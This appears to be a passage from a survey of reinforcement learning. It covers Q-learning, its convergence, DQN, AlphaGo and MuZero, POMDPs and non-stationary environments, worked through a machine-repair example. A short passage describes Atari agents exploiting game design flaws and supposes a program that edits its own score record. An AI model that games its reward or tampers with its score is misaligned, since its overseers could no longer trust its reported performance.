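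Biologists could already use dynamic programming to calculate an animal's best behavior. In *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, the thesis he submitted in May 1989, Watkins thought it implausible that animals did such calculations themselves, so he looked for ways to organize the calculations that would suit an animal with little memory and no model of its environment.

He wasn't quite the first to make the connection. Barto, Sutton and Watkins credit Paul Werbos, who in 1977 proposed learning methods based on dynamic programming in a paper on forecasting global crises and models of intelligence. That same year, Ian Witten published an adaptive controller for Markov environments. According to Sutton, Witten was the first to update predictions of a discounted sum using this kind of error.

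### Three steps of Q-learning

Watkins's simplest method was Q-learning. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it changes one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α[r + γ × the largest Q in state s′]

In the example of the machine that wears out, γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and every estimate starts at zero. The learner runs the good machine, which wears out. It then runs the worn machine once and repairs it.

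| Step | State and action | Reward | Next state | Target in brackets | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good, run | 10 | Worn | 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | Worn, run | 4 | Worn | 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 4 | 2 |
| 3 | Worn, repair | −5 | Good | −5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5 | −0.25 |

The correct values are 77.1, 62.0 and 64.4, so the estimates are still far off. They also wrongly rank running the worn machine above repairing it. A learner that always chose the action with the higher estimate would never make another repair. Its estimate for running a worn machine would climb to 40, the value of never repairing, and stay there.

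The learner therefore has to keep trying actions that look worse. Singh and colleagues describe a tradeoff between exploitation, taking the action that is best on current knowledge, and exploration, taking another action to improve that knowledge. A common compromise is to choose at random on, say, one step in ten. Watkins writes that reinforcement learning provides only half an algorithm, and controlling exploration is the other half. When he teaches Q-learning on a grid of 250,000 cells, the half-trained learner keeps to roundabout paths it found early by chance. Starting with estimates that are too high would fix this, but would make the learner explore far too much in a larger problem.

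Howard's policy iteration needed the probabilities in the machine's table, 0.8 and 0.2, to average over what might happen next. Q-learning doesn't need them because it learns from observed outcomes. Once its estimates are correct, running a good machine gives a target of 79.4 if the machine stays good and 68.0 if it wears out. The machine stays good four times in five, so these targets average 77.1, the value Howard's equations would give.

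Howard could also examine a bad policy on paper without harm, whereas a Q-learner has to take a bad action to find out about it, and the machine's owner bears the consequences. One way to avoid this is to train the learner in a simulation, as Barto's student Robert Crites did for four elevators in a ten-story building. Crites estimated that this system had more than 10²² states. Barto tried to write down its transition probabilities but found it impractical, because they depended on passengers arriving, buttons being pressed and elevators moving at the same time. The simulator could still produce examples of what happened next. After 60,000 simulated hours, which took four days, the learned policy did better in simulation than any other control method the researchers knew, but they never tried it in a real building.

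The problem Powell complains about, that transition tables are almost never computable, is therefore less of an obstacle to reinforcement learning than to Howard's method. But someone still has to build a simulator that resembles the real system or let the program learn on the real one.

### When the estimates converge

Watkins sketched a proof in his thesis that Q-learning finds the correct values. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, pointed out that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1. They published a full proof together. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, assume that the environment is an MDP with fixed probabilities and finitely many states and actions. They also require the following:

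- The learner stores a separate estimate for each action in each state.
- It tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- Rewards have an upper and a lower limit, and γ is below 1. (With γ = 1, the process must be certain to end.)
- For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

The last condition is that the learning rate shrinks, but not too quickly. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy it. Rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too quickly, so the initial guess would keep half its weight forever. With a constant rate of 0.5, the estimates would never settle. Even if the estimated value of a good machine had reached 77.1, one breakdown would pull it down to 72.5.

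The proof uses an imaginary deck of cards. Each card records one step of experience, and the cards are stacked in order, with the initial guesses on the bottom card. To take an action, a player finds the latest card with the current state and that action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and moves to its next state, keeping only the cards below. On tails, the player looks further down for another match. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial guess and stops.

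With the three cards from the machine, repairing a worn machine has a one-half chance of giving a reward of −5 and a good machine. Running that good machine has a one-half chance of giving 10, so it is worth 5. The repair is therefore worth 0.5 × (−5 + 0.9 × 5) = −0.25, which is the learner's estimate after step 3. Watkins and Dayan proved that the learner's current estimates are always the correct action values for the card game. As the deck grows, the game becomes more like the real MDP.

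Tsitsiklis, a control theorist, gave another proof in 1994 that Q-learning converges, treating it as a noisy form of value iteration. The discount factor shrinks errors in the average Q-learning update as it does in value iteration, while the falling learning rates smooth out the noise. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) notes that Tsitsiklis's approach allows a much wider range of update orders, and that later researchers built on it to calculate how fast the estimates converge.

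These theorems apply to the learner's estimates, not its behavior. A learner could toss a fair coin whenever the machine was worn, and its estimates would still converge. It would eventually learn the correct value of 64.4 for a repair, but its coin-tossing policy would be worth only 59.7 from the same state. The theorems also require the learner to try everything repeatedly, which can be impossible. The owner of Bellman's gold mines, for example, has only one machine and can't keep experimenting after it breaks down.

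### Replacing the table

A table with an entry for every state and action would be too large to be practical for Crites's elevators. Barto, Sutton and Watkins proposed using neural networks to estimate the values instead. Such a function approximator calculates each value from features of the state, using adjustable weights. It needs far less storage than a table and can estimate values for states the learner has never visited.

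But states then share weights, so correcting the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others. Suppose a crude approximator for the worn-out machine has one weight, w, and values a worn machine at w and a good one at 2w. The policy is to repair every worn machine, and the learner uses the TD rule. If w is 10, a repair has a target of −5 + 0.9 × 20 = 13, so the learner raises w. That also raises the value of a good machine, and therefore the target for the next repair. If the learner trains only on records of repairs, w grows without limit.

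If it trains on every step as it happens, there are on average five runs of a good machine for each repair, and these hold w down. With a small enough learning rate, w settles around 31.7. A good machine then has a value of 63.3 and a worn one 31.7, when the correct figures are 77.1 and 64.4. The values are stable but wrong, because one weight cannot represent both. (They still favor repairing a worn machine over running it.)

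Researchers knew about this problem from the start. Watkins showed in his thesis that Q-learning might not converge correctly without a table. Sutton had proved convergence only for special cases of linear prediction. Bradtke found a version of Q-learning that provably reaches the best controller for many problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which Simon had chosen at Carnegie for their convenience. A slightly different version was guaranteed to work only if it started close enough to the answer.

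Control theorists grew more interested in reinforcement learning. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented Q-learning at the American Control Conference as a simple method for Markov decision problems with unknown transition probabilities. Tsitsiklis then joined Dimitri Bertsekas, the author of a standard textbook on dynamic programming, to write *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (1996), which treats learning with approximators as a branch of dynamic programming.

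### From decision maker to agent

Watkins helped to write two papers, three years apart, that describe the same model in different words. Control engineers had a third set.

| Part of the model | Barto, Sutton and Watkins, 1989 | Control engineering | Watkins and Dayan, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever or whatever chooses | Decision maker | Controller | Agent |
| What the choices affect | System | Plant | World |
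| What is chosen | Action | Control signal | Action |
| Number received at each step | Payoff | Cost, with the sign reversed | Reward |

"Return" remained the name for the discounted sum. The vocabulary changed gradually, since Watkins and Dayan also call the agent "a controller" and use "payoff" once. Sutton and Barto explain in their textbook that they prefer "agent", "environment" and "action" because more readers understand these words than the engineers' terms.

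The Bellman equation and every number in the three updates above are the same under the new vocabulary, but the agent has less information than the earlier decision maker. Howard's decision maker has a full description of the problem, while Watkins's agent sees one state at a time and has to act to learn more. "Agent" is a good name for a program that learns this way, but an engineer could call the same program an adaptive controller.

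The new description also tends to leave out the people who choose the reward. Watkins and Dayan's agent "receives" a reward, as an animal might receive food. Researchers still chose the failure signal for the pole, but this wording makes it easier to think of the reward as the agent's own goal. Sutton later proposed, in his reward hypothesis, that all goals can be thought of as maximizing reward.

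Some evidence from animals suggests that the model describes more than behavior. In experiments in the late 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory found that dopamine neurons respond strongly to a reward only when the animal does not expect it. As the animal learns that a cue predicts the reward, the burst of activity moves to the cue. A TD error changes in the same way. Barto says that neuroscientists now almost universally accept that these bursts carry errors in predicting reward, and he says more cautiously that they might be TD errors. Such a signal would help explain how an animal learns, but would not establish that everything the animal does maximizes a discounted sum.

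What a learning program keeps track of depends on its algorithm. A Q-learner stores estimates of future reward and compares them whenever it acts. In an actor-critic system, only the critic holds such estimates. After training, an engineer can remove the critic, and an actor that has learned to balance a pole will still balance it.

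## What did game-playing programs show, from checkers to Go?

The convergence theorem for Q-learning does not apply when a neural network replaces the table, so researchers had to test whether learning from reward would work on large problems. They ran many of the best-known experiments on games. Checkers, backgammon and Go were useful tests because they have far too many positions to list, but the result of a game is easy to determine.

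### Checkers

Arthur Samuel of IBM began his work on checkers before these methods had names. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a program could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote it in 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. Each score was a weighted sum of terms such as piece advantage and mobility. The program then worked backward to give the current position a backed-up score, assuming it would choose the highest score on its own turns and its opponent would choose the lowest.

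The program learned by changing the weights. After each move, it compared the score it had given its previous position with the backed-up score of the current one. Suppose the earlier score was 4 and the backed-up score was 10. The earlier score was probably too low, so the terms that had raised it should count for more and those that had lowered it for less. In practice, the program recorded how often each term had the same sign as the error and set the weights from that record. An earlier estimate moved toward a later one that rested on more information, as in temporal-difference (TD) learning.

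Unlike the TD rule, Samuel's learning rule did not include a reward. The program used the results of games only to choose between two versions of itself. One version, Alpha, adjusted its weights as it played, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck.

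A program can make its scores agree with each other and still play badly. If it scored every position as zero, it would never find an error, but the scores wouldn't help it choose a move. Samuel warned that the program might end up counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes. He prevented this by fixing the piece-advantage term himself, and regarded the term as one of the instructions that defined the task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to get better at losing its pieces.

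Samuel also needed something like a discount factor. Another version of the program stored about 53,000 positions with their scores. When it had two kings against one, every move led to a win sooner or later, so the scores didn't favor the quickest win. Samuel reduced the size of the score slightly for each move of look-ahead, which made the program choose early wins and late losses, as a γ just below 1 would.

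After 28 games against itself, the version of Samuel's checkers program that adjusted its weights had become "a better-than-average player", though it could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* described a much stronger program that looked further ahead but still could not outplay checkers masters.

### Backgammon

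Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, to test whether Sutton's TD method could handle complex problems. His paper *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* addresses the same question.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that took in the number of checkers at each place on the backgammon board. It estimated the chances of four results: a normal win or a "gammon", which counts double, for either side. The program tried every legal move for its dice roll and chose the one with the highest expected points. For example, a position with a 50 percent chance of a normal win, 15 percent of winning a gammon, 30 percent of a normal loss and 5 percent of losing a gammon is worth 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.4 points.

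The network played both sides, starting with random weights. After each move, the TD rule corrected the network's earlier estimates toward the latest one. At the end of the game, it corrected them toward the actual result. This result served the same purpose as Samuel's fixed term, because a network that rated every position the same would be wrong at the end of each game.

The network began by playing randomly, so early games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. Within a few thousand games it had learned basic tactics, such as hitting the opponent's exposed checkers. After 200,000 games, which would take a person playing 20 games a day 27 years, a network with 40 hidden units played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from experts' games.

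Neurogammon also used hand-designed features, such as the strength of a blockade. When Tesauro added these to the new network, it became much better than any earlier program. All the versions that played against experts used these features.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Three leading players | 51 | −13 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 |
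| 2.1 | Bill Robertie, a former world champion | 40 | −1 |

Luck can strongly affect the results of a few dozen games, so the change in how experts played is better evidence. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, and neither its designer nor the best players had known that move was better. Some players tried it in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared.

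The network's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than many of the differences between a good move and a better one. But the moves it compared led to similar positions, so its errors on them were similar too. If two moves are worth 0.12 and 0.08 points and the network overrates both by 0.1, it still chooses the better one.

Tesauro thought that backgammon had helped. The dice exposed the program to a wide variety of positions and helped bring even random games to an end. They also meant that a small change in the position usually changed the chance of winning only slightly. Early attempts to repeat the success in chess, Go and checkers did less well. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reports that many researchers came to believe the approach worked only in backgammon.

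### Atari

Mnih and colleagues, at the London company DeepMind, combined Q-learning with a much larger neural network, which they called a deep Q-network (DQN). It learned to play seven Atari 2600 video games, with the same network design and learning method for each. DQN received the screen image, the change in the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible actions, but no information about what the objects on the screen were.

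A single frame is an incomplete state because it doesn't show which way a ball is moving. DQN therefore used the last four frames it had received. It normally received only every fourth frame of the game, but this made the blinking lasers in Space Invaders invisible, so the researchers used every third frame for that game.

DQN's developers also changed the reward, counting any gain in points as 1 and any loss as −1 so that they could use the same learning rate for every game. As a result, training did not favor a target worth 200 points over one worth 10. They evaluated DQN by the actual game score, which was not quite what they had trained it to maximize.

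Learning from each step as it happens causes two problems. Successive frames are nearly identical, and the current policy determines which frames the network learns from next. If that policy mostly moves left, the network will soon be learning almost entirely from the left side of the screen. DQN addressed these problems with experience replay, storing the last million steps and learning from random batches of 32, which mixed recent steps with those from older policies.

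In 2015 DeepMind added a target network. In Q-learning, the target for each estimate depends on other estimates, so changing the network's weights also moves the target. DeepMind calculated the targets from a separate copy of the network and synced it with the main network only once every 10,000 updates.

In the worn-out machine example, the approximator's single weight w grew without limit when it learned only from repairs. Freezing a copy of w makes learning steadier but doesn't stop this growth. If w starts at 10, the frozen copy keeps the target at 13 while w approaches it, but the target jumps to 18.4 when the copy is updated. DQN also had no guarantee of convergence, although the 2013 experiments never diverged.

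Replay made a bigger difference than the target network. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* describes a severe drop in performance without replay. In one set of tests on Breakout, DQN scored 317 with both, 241 without the target network, 10 without replay and 3 with neither.

The 2015 version learned 49 games, with about 38 days of playing time for each. It beat the best earlier reinforcement-learning results on 43 of them. On 29, it reached at least 75 percent of a professional game tester's score, on a scale where random play counts as zero.

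DQN was best at games that call for quick reactions. In 2013 it averaged 168 in Breakout, against 31 for an expert human player, but only 1,705 in Seaquest, against 28,010 for the human. Mnih and colleagues explained that games like Seaquest require strategies that extend over long periods. The discount factor probably added to the difficulty, because with γ = 0.99 and 15 decisions a second, a reward one minute away counts for only about 0.01% of its full value.

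In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a room full of hazards to reach the first points, the 2015 version of DQN scored zero. DQN explored by sometimes choosing an action at random. If a game gives no points until the player has made ten correct choices in a row from 18 actions, random play will succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. Until then, the program gets no rewards to learn from. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, improved the results substantially by starting the program from checkpoints that human players had reached, so that it needed fewer correct random choices to reach a reward.

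### Go

Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with 30 to 40 in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring its positions. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned to judge them in three stages:

1. A policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 30 million positions recorded on an online Go server. It predicted 57 percent of moves correctly.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a win, training made the moves it had played more likely, and after a loss, less likely. The copy went on to beat the original network in more than 80 percent of games.
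3. A value network learned to predict who would win from a given position if the improved policy played both sides. DeepMind took each of its 30 million training positions from a different game, because a network trained on whole games had memorized their results.

On its turn, AlphaGo combined these judgments in a tree search that simulated many lines of play from the current position. At each step of a simulation, the search chose the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus that favored promising moves the search had seldom tried. In simplified form, the bonus is P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.

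Suppose one move has an average result of 0.10, P = 0.4 and nine tries. Its total is 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. Another has an average of 0.05, P = 0.2 and one try, for a total of 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The search tries the second move next, even though its average result is lower.

When a line of play reached a new position, the value network estimated who would win, and a faster, cruder policy played the game out to the end. AlphaGo averaged the two results and used the average to update its rating of every move along the line. After thousands of simulations, it played the move it had tried most often. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 200 million for Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

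The search took P from the network trained to imitate people, because this worked better than using the one trained to win. This was probably because people's moves gave the search a wider range of options, while the reward-trained network concentrated on a single move. Reward training helped mainly through the value network, which learned from games played by the stronger, reward-trained network.

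In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one in Seoul. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

AlphaGo's reward did not depend on the margin of victory, so a move with a 95 percent chance of winning by half a point was better than one with a 90 percent chance of winning by thirty. AlphaGo received no reward during the match with Lee because its training was over and its weights were fixed.

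### What AlphaGo Zero and MuZero removed

AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games or hand-made features. It started from random play, and a single network estimated both the move probabilities and the value of each position. After each game against itself, the network learned to predict the eventual winner and the moves that its search had favored. Because the search looked further ahead, it usually found better moves than the network alone. Samuel's program had also learned from its own look-ahead, but in AlphaGo Zero the result of each game also corrected the network's estimates. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

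AlphaGo Zero still needed the rules of Go to compute the position after each move in its search. MuZero (2019) instead learned a model that took a sequence of actions and predicted the rewards, the value and the likely next moves, without having to predict what the board or screen would look like. MuZero matched the best earlier program of this kind in Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and set a new record over 57 Atari games. It still had to learn by playing the real games, which supplied the legal moves and the reward.

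| Program | Human knowledge of good play | How it looked ahead | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program | List of terms, fixed value for pieces | Known rules | Its own later scores |
| TD-Gammon | Hand-made features | Known rules | Later estimates, points at the end |
| DQN | None | Did not look ahead | Later estimates, changes in score |
| AlphaGo | 30 million positions, hand-made features | Known rules | Human moves, wins and losses |
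| AlphaGo Zero | None | Known rules | Its own search, wins and losses |
| MuZero | None | Learned model | Its own search, wins and losses or score |

### Why games suited the formalism

Samuel chose checkers partly because it has a definite goal and definite, known rules. He noted that many problems of economic importance have no such rules.

In Go and chess, both players can see almost everything that matters. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, class both games as fully observable, which means that the best move depends only on the current state. In Go, that state includes slightly more than the current board because the rules forbid some repetitions of earlier positions, so AlphaGo Zero also received a record of recent positions.

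The rules of a board game never change, and a computer can apply them exactly. Go played on a computer is the same game people play on a board, whereas Crites's simulated elevators only resembled those in a building. A program can therefore practice in simulation and use the same policy in a match. In self-play, however, the opponent improves along with the learner, so the learner is, strictly speaking, in one of Shapley's stochastic games rather than a fixed MDP. Tesauro warned that in games without dice, a program playing itself might see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that looks fine against itself.

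Games also end, which keeps the return finite without discounting and ensures that the program learns whether it won. A game without dice may not end, though, because two random players might repeat the same moves forever unless the rules forbid it. A program can lose millions of games while it learns, since losing uses only computing time. Tesauro pointed out that a program learning to trade in financial markets might have only a fixed amount of past data. A catalog company has a similar problem, since it must pay for every experiment and wait for customers to respond.

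In these games, the score is clear and the player cannot change how it is calculated. A Go program can only place stones or pass, and neither action changes the rule for deciding who won. But a program can still score well in ways the designers did not intend. Mnih and colleagues mention earlier Atari players, produced by an evolutionary method, that exploited design flaws in several games. These players earned their points under the rules as programmed. A program that could edit the record of its score would have another way to increase its reward.

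The results are strong evidence that training on reward can produce skills beyond those of the people who set the reward, even with neural networks, whose training isn't guaranteed to succeed. They are much weaker evidence about tasks where the reward only roughly measures what people want. Go programs were rewarded for winning, which was exactly what their designers wanted. A company that rewards a program for sales might also care whether customers regret their purchases, and success at Go doesn't show how the program would treat those customers.

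Reward-based training has spread well beyond games, and Luo and colleagues describe a field now divided between work built on large language models and work on more specialized tasks. They also report that agents with superhuman scores on one test can fail badly after minor changes to the environment. A high score in a game with fixed rules is poor evidence that a program could cope with such changes, because they never occur in the game.

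## When do the assumptions about state, stationarity and a separate agent fail?

A Go program sees the whole board, plays under rules that never change, and runs on a computer that no move can damage. These conditions satisfy three assumptions of the MDP: the decision maker knows the state, the environment is stationary, and the agent is separate from the environment. Outside games, all three can fail. Extended models can handle each failure, but they are usually much harder to solve.

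### Hidden states

When the decision maker can see the state, the past no longer matters, so each state needs only one action and one value.

Suppose the owner of the machine that wears out can't see the wear and has to judge it from the items the machine makes. A good machine makes a faulty item with probability 0.1, and a worn one with probability 0.5. If a sound item earns 11.5 and a faulty one loses 3.5, average earnings are still 10 and 4. The latest item is a poor substitute for the state, because either machine can produce a faulty one.

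In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent may not know which state it is in. Howard compared an MDP to a frog jumping between lily pads. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, adds fog to this comparison, so the frog is no longer sure which pad it is on.

The owner can still calculate how likely the machine is to be worn. One step after a repair, that probability is 0.2. If the next item is faulty, there are two possible explanations:

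- The machine is worn and made a faulty item, with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.
- The machine is good and made a faulty item anyway, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

The probability that the machine is worn therefore rises to 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. A sound item would have lowered it to about 0.12. A good machine may also have worn out while making the item, so after the fault the owner starts the next step with a 0.64 probability that the machine is worn.

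This belief can serve as a new state because it contains everything in the record of past items that matters for the future, and the next belief depends only on the present one, the action and the next item. The Bellman equation therefore works with beliefs in place of states, as it did for the coin tester in Wald's problem. Monahan counts Wald's sequential sampling as a special case of the POMDP and credits Drake with the first explicit model. Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) was another early treatment, from control theory.

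With γ = 0.9, the owner should repair the machine once the belief reaches about 0.78. The first item after a repair reveals nothing, because the machine is certainly good when it makes it. After that, the best response to a fault depends on what came before:

| Items since the repair | Belief before the fault | After the fault | At the next step | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second is faulty | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.64 | Run |
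| Second is sound, third is faulty | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.74 | Run |
| Second and third are sound, fourth is faulty | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.79 | Repair |

A newly repaired machine is worth 68.8 to this owner, compared with 77.1 if the wear were visible. The owner should therefore pay up to 8.3 for a gauge that shows it.

Using the belief as the state makes the calculation much harder. The original machine had two states, but a belief can be any number from 0 to 1, so value iteration can't work through a list of states. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, addressed this by proving that when a finite number of steps remain, the best expected return is a convex, piecewise-linear function of the belief.

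The expected return of any fixed plan, plotted against the owner's probability that the machine is worn, is a straight line. With three steps left, running the machine three times brings 24.3 if it is good, 10.8 if it is worn, and an expected return in between if the owner is unsure. Repairing it and then running it twice brings 11.1 either way. The lines cross at a probability of about 0.98, so the owner should repair only if almost certain that the machine is worn. A program can store these two lines instead of a value for every probability.

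But the number of possible lines grows very fast, because a plan has to cover every series of items that might appear. The machine has 2 plans for one step, 6 for two, 42 for three, 1,806 for four and more than three million for five. Most of these plans are never the best at any belief, and a program can discard them, but it must identify them first. Additional hidden states make the problem harder. Bellman's factory machine with ten billion states would need a belief of almost ten billion numbers.

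*The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* later extended Howard's policy iteration to beliefs. But Monahan warned that simple rules usually stop being optimal when observations are imperfect, sometimes even with only two hidden states. The owner's single threshold is an exception. A POMDP also requires the decision maker to know every probability in the model, including how often each kind of machine makes faulty items.

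Programs that learn usually approximate the belief. DQN used the last few frames, and other programs use recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the chosen state leaves out information needed for prediction, the agent solves a different problem from the one its designers intended.

Powell's *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* defines the state as all the information, including beliefs, needed to model what happens from now on. By this definition every properly modeled problem is Markovian, so Powell objects to the idea that some problems are non-Markovian until someone fixes them. But he adds that any model of a real application may be non-Markovian, because the modeler may have left something out. The difficulty then lies in choosing the state rather than in the mathematics, which cannot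 identify what is missing.

### Rules that change

If the environment is stationary, the best policy for an infinite horizon stays the best, and past experience is a reliable guide to the future. Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning converges depends on stationarity.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list four ways conditions change once a program is in use: its own actions may change its surroundings, outside conditions such as demand may shift, the people in charge may change the goal, and situations may arise that never came up in training. Their main example of the first is the ride service Lyft, where sending a driver to a passenger changes where drivers are available for later requests. In an MDP, though, moving a driver is an ordinary change of state, and it appears as a change in the rules only if the program's state omits the drivers' positions.

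Other learners are a more serious problem. The smuggler's best policy was to always use the west cove when the customs officer mostly watched the east one. If the officer learns from this and starts watching the west cove every night, the same policy gains nothing, and the smuggler's past successes are evidence for the wrong choice. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call this kind of learning retrospective because it uses past data to improve a policy. They argue that a program surrounded by other learners needs to predict how those learners will change.

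The shrinking learning rates that make Q-learning converge also make it slow to adapt to change. If a learner's estimate is the average of everything it has observed, and the true value changes after 1,000 observations, the estimate needs another 1,000 to move halfway to the new value. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, it would need only seven, but it would keep fluctuating even if the true value stayed the same. Behdin and colleagues cite an experiment in which an MDP switched repeatedly and a Q-learner with a constant rate consistently outperformed one that converged.

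Abel and colleagues criticize three dogmas, the second of which is that learning is a search for a solution and can stop once it finds one. They trace this view partly to the MDP, which always has a best policy to find. They propose treating learning as continual adaptation instead.

Continual reinforcement learning studies problems in which the best agents never stop learning. Whether a problem is continual depends on the agents available as well as the environment. Researchers have solved checkers, so a program with the solution has nothing left to learn, but a small network that can't represent the solution might do better by adapting to the positions it currently faces. The "big world hypothesis" is that the real world is always too complex for any agent in it to represent fully. Atari games are the opposite case. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forager* that the games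 need only 128 bytes of working memory, while DQN had over 1.7 million adjustable weights.

### Is the MDP to blame?

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the field's standard foundations work against continual learning. They replace the MDP with a history process, in which the probability of the next observation can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent still keeps a summary of its history, called its state, but this summary doesn't have to be Markovian. No history occurs twice, so the agent can't go back and try something else.

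Without a fixed best policy, we need another way to judge an agent. One way is to compare, at each step, the return the agent can expect from its present situation with the return it could expect if it changed its policy in some systematic way, such as always repairing the machine. The average shortfall is the agent's regret. An agent is "hindsight rational" if its regret shrinks to zero for every change in a chosen set.

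One objection to regret is that nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. Bowling and Elelimy reply that an agent that chooses randomly enough can estimate this from its own experience, by giving more weight to the occasions when it happened to act as the altered policy would have. They accept another objection, that regret can't rank agents because different agents end up in different situations.

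Their standard also barely penalizes irreversible mistakes. Suppose the owner of Bellman's gold mines carelessly breaks the digging machine on the first day. No policy could bring any gold after that, so regret is zero at every later step and average regret shrinks toward zero. An ordinary expected return would count all the lost gold.

Defenders of the MDP can reply that it never required fixed rules. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats stationary MDPs as one type of MDP. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and calls the MDP itself a definition of a continual learning problem. A modeler can often remove the change by adding information to the state. For example, if a repair costs 5 in summer and 16 in winter, including the season gives four states instead of two, and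 the problem again has a fixed best policy.

If the changes never repeat, the state has to include the date or the whole history. The model is still formally an MDP, but each state occurs at most once. A learner can't try every action in every state infinitely often, so the convergence theorem no longer applies. The learner has to assume that some dates or histories resemble others, and the MDP formalism doesn't specify which ones.

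The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which assumptions are useful, and less about what an MDP can describe. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) notes that history-based environments can express the same kinds of problems as POMDPs with infinitely many states. Bowling and Elelimy say that they object to the assumptions that usually accompany MDPs, such as being able to return to earlier states, and that switching to POMDPs would not remove those assumptions. Changing the formalism also has a drawback because, as Behdin and colleagues point out, standard convergence results depend on the Markov property, and researchers still have to work out which weaker guarantees hold without it.

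Tang and colleagues' experiments give the defenders some support. In their simulated world, an agent looks for mushrooms but sees only its surroundings, and a mushroom's value may change over time. Tang and colleagues treat a changing reward as a form of partial observability because the agent cannot see what drives the change. Networks without memory gradually lost the ability to learn. Methods designed to preserve that ability helped somewhat, but adding memory helped more. Even the agents with memory did worse than simple search programs written for comparison.

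Evidence from commercial systems is harder to interpret. Behdin and colleagues cite Cursor Tab, a code-suggestion program that handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers update it from users' responses every 1.5 to 2 hours. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. This is good evidence for learning from recent users, but the improvement could come from frequent retraining by engineers just as well as from an agent that never stops learning. The training also counts only the reward for a single suggestion, so we can learn little from it about long-term planning.

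Behdin and colleagues also consider the objection that fixed policies are safer because people can test them thoroughly before release. They answer that a fixed policy becomes unreliable as the world changes. Both points can be true. A test before release covers only the program's policy at that time, so a program that keeps learning needs testing for as long as it runs. Before adopting their learning system worldwide, Lyft's engineers compared it with the alternative by switching between the two in live use.

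### Where does the agent end?

The remaining assumption is that the agent and the environment are separate. The Bellman equation compares several actions in the same state, as if the choice came from outside the environment. Under this assumption, the agent can calculate for any length of time without changing the state, and nothing in the environment can damage its policy.

Sutton and Barto place the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's control rather than at the surface of its body, so they count a robot's motors as part of the environment. Someone studying a different decision might instead treat "pick up the cup" as an action and count the motor signals as part of the agent.

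The optimal value can change with where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) considers a step that processes observations before a learner receives them, which can count as part of either side. Suppose a gauge on the factory machine measures wear, but a program passes on only whether each item is faulty. If the program is part of the environment, the best possible value of a new machine is 68.8. If it is part of the agent, the environment's output includes the wear, and the best possible value is 77.1. The factory is the same in both cases, and many learning algorithms behave identically wherever the boundary is drawn, so the "optimal value" depends partly on how the problem is described.

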